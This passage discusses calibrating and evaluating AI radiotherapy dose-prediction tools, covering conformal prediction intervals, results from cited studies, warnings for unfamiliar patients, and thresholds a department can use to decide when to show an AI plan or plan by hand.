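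These minimums are attractive for rare tumours, but the 90% is an average over all the sets of nine patients the developer might have drawn. A set with unusually small errors gives an interval that is too narrow, and for one set in 20 the true coverage will be below 72%. The minimum also applies to each subgroup that gets its own interval. If 12 of 20 chordoma patients have tumours of the skull base and eight have tumours of the lower spine, the second group is too small for a 90% interval.

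Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, tested the method on head and neck cancer. They used 200 patients for training and repeatedly split another 100 at random into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing. Because the doses at different points within one patient are not independent, each patient contributed a single score. Coverage was close to 90%, as the theory predicts.

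The intervals were very wide. When the researchers required them to contain the true dose at every point in the body, the typical interval in an organ at risk spanned 56 Gy. When they required this at only 90% of points and calibrated targets and organs separately, the typical interval spanned 15.4 Gy in the organs and 8.6 Gy in the targets. An interval of 15 Gy is of little use to an oncologist deciding whether to lower an organ's dose by 2 Gy.

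Brodeur and colleagues attribute part of the intervals' width to the fact that a patient can have several acceptable plans. One plan may spare the left parotid gland and sacrifice the right, and another may do the opposite. Intervals that allow for both plans at each point also allow for a plan that gives both glands a high dose, which nobody would accept. The researchers recommend that future work target clinically meaningful properties of the whole dose. For a dashboard, this could mean an interval for each organ's mean dose.

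The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble the calibration patients, and the consequences can be severe when they don't. Fischer, Willms and colleagues (2024) used a related method in *Subgroup-Specific Risk-Controlled Dose Estimation in Radiotherapy* to put intervals around a network's estimate of the dose from individual beam shapes, aiming for no more than 10% of the true doses to fall outside them.

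| Tumour site | Outside the interval, whole image | Outside, in the beam | Outside, in the beam, after subgroup calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 41.5% | 97.0% | 8.4% |
| Liver | 89.8% | 99.6% | 4.1% |
| Breast | 62.0% | 100% | 4.8% |
| Head and neck | 8.9% | 100% | 17.6% |
| Lymph nodes | 9.4% | 93.4% | 2.4% |

The failures in the whole image probably occurred because the calibration and test images contained different proportions of background, where the dose is close to zero. Even at the two sites that met the 10% target overall, nearly all the doses in the beam fell outside their intervals. Fischer and colleagues then widened the intervals until both the beam and the background met the target in the calibration data. This worked at every site except the head and neck, but it made the intervals so wide that no dose in the background fell outside them.

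The method worked well on lymph node cases, which the network had never trained on, but the calibration data included a lymph node patient. The result therefore supports calibrating a planner on a type of tumour it wasn't trained on. It doesn't show whether the method works for a type missing from both the training and calibration data.

Coverage also counts all misses equally, although underestimating the dose to the spinal cord is more dangerous than overestimating it. For such cases, *Training-Aware Risk Control for Intensity Modulated Radiation Therapies Quality Assurance* (2025) favours methods that limit a chosen measure of risk, which would let a department penalise the more dangerous error more heavily.

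### Warnings for unfamiliar patients

A tool that can't handle an unusual patient should at least warn the oncologist. It could do so when several copies of a model disagree, which ARCliDS shows as uncertainty bars, or when a model reconstructs the input poorly, which the Beijing plan-checking tool uses to spot anomalies.

Disagreement between networks is a useful but unreliable sign of error. Brodeur and colleagues trained 16 networks and made the intervals wider where the networks disagreed and narrower where they agreed. When the intervals had to cover 90% of points, this narrowed the typical interval outside the targets and organs from 19.2 to 12.6 Gy, so disagreement tended to mark the larger errors. But when they had to cover every point, it widened the typical interval in the organs from 56 to 80 Gy, the widest the researchers allowed. The researchers attribute this to isolated points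 where the prediction was badly wrong but the networks largely agreed.

Simple rules catch some of the errors that checking for disagreement misses. Software that finds only one kidney should prompt the user to confirm whether a surgeon removed the other, and wait for an answer before continuing. This rule would have caught the missing kidneys in Heidelberg.

Developers can test a warning for unfamiliar patients by leaving one common tumour type out of the training data and checking whether the warning flags patients who have it. If it flags all 59 of 59 such patients, it probably misses fewer than 5% of patients as unusual as those. Developers also need to count how often it flags ordinary patients.

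### When to show the tool and when to plan by hand

Before installing the software, a department should write down what makes two patients comparable. A reasonable definition would require the same part of the body, the same treatment technique, similar previous surgery and a similar distance between the target and the organ that limits the dose. The physicist then counts the comparable patients on whom the AI planner has been tested, at this hospital or at partners with the same equipment, and calculates the highest failure rate compatible with the results. The limits below are starting points for discussion.

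| Failure rate could be as high as | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | No flawed plan in 59 patients, or one in 93 | Show the AI plan and the dashboard as usual |
| More than 5%, up to 15% | No flawed plan in 19 patients, or one in 30 | Show them with the number of comparable patients and flawed plans, and have a second oncologist review the plan |
| More than 15%, or any unresolved warning | One flawed plan in 20 patients | Withhold the AI plan and plan by hand |

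A series of 20 patients with no flawed plans falls in the middle row. The display could state that the planner produced no flawed plans when tested on 20 comparable patients, but that up to one plan in seven could still be flawed.

The department has to decide separately about each part of the display, because some parts depend on patient data more than others. The dose-volume curves and any recalculated alternative plan are calculated from physics, so oncologists can use them for any tumour, and equally for plans made by a person, once someone has checked the contours by hand. The software should show how many patients a reference band includes, and below 19 it should draw their individual curves instead of a shaded range. An outcome counterfactual requires data that include enough failures or complications, as well as enough patients. If fewer than about ten comparable patients had the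 event being predicted, or if none received a dose near the proposed one, the software should hide the predicted probability and show only the dose. Under this rule, the ARCliDS liver display would not have shown a tumour control curve.

Planning by hand is not necessarily safer. A planner who has seen two chordomas may have seen fewer than the software's training data included, and Cancer Care Ontario warns that few specialists treat rare cancers, which can delay treatment. If nobody at the hospital has planned a similar case, it is better to send the scan to a specialist centre for planning or review. If that would take too long, an AI draft that two oncologists check closely may be the best option, but they should know that their check is the draft's first real test.

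Whatever the department decides, it should add the following to the decision record described earlier, so that other hospitals can use it:

- the scan, the AI's contours and the corrected ones, with standard names for every structure
- the prescription, the machine settings and the recalculated dose
- previous surgery, implants and the treatment technique
- any warnings and the number of comparable patients shown
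- the reason for choosing that dose
- recurrences and side effects, with their dates

The record should also cover patients for whom the department withheld the tool. Without them, the pooled data will contain mostly patients the software could already handle, and the failure rate will look lower than it is. Staff can run the planner on these patients' scans after treatment has begun, without using its output in their care, and have a specialist judge the result.
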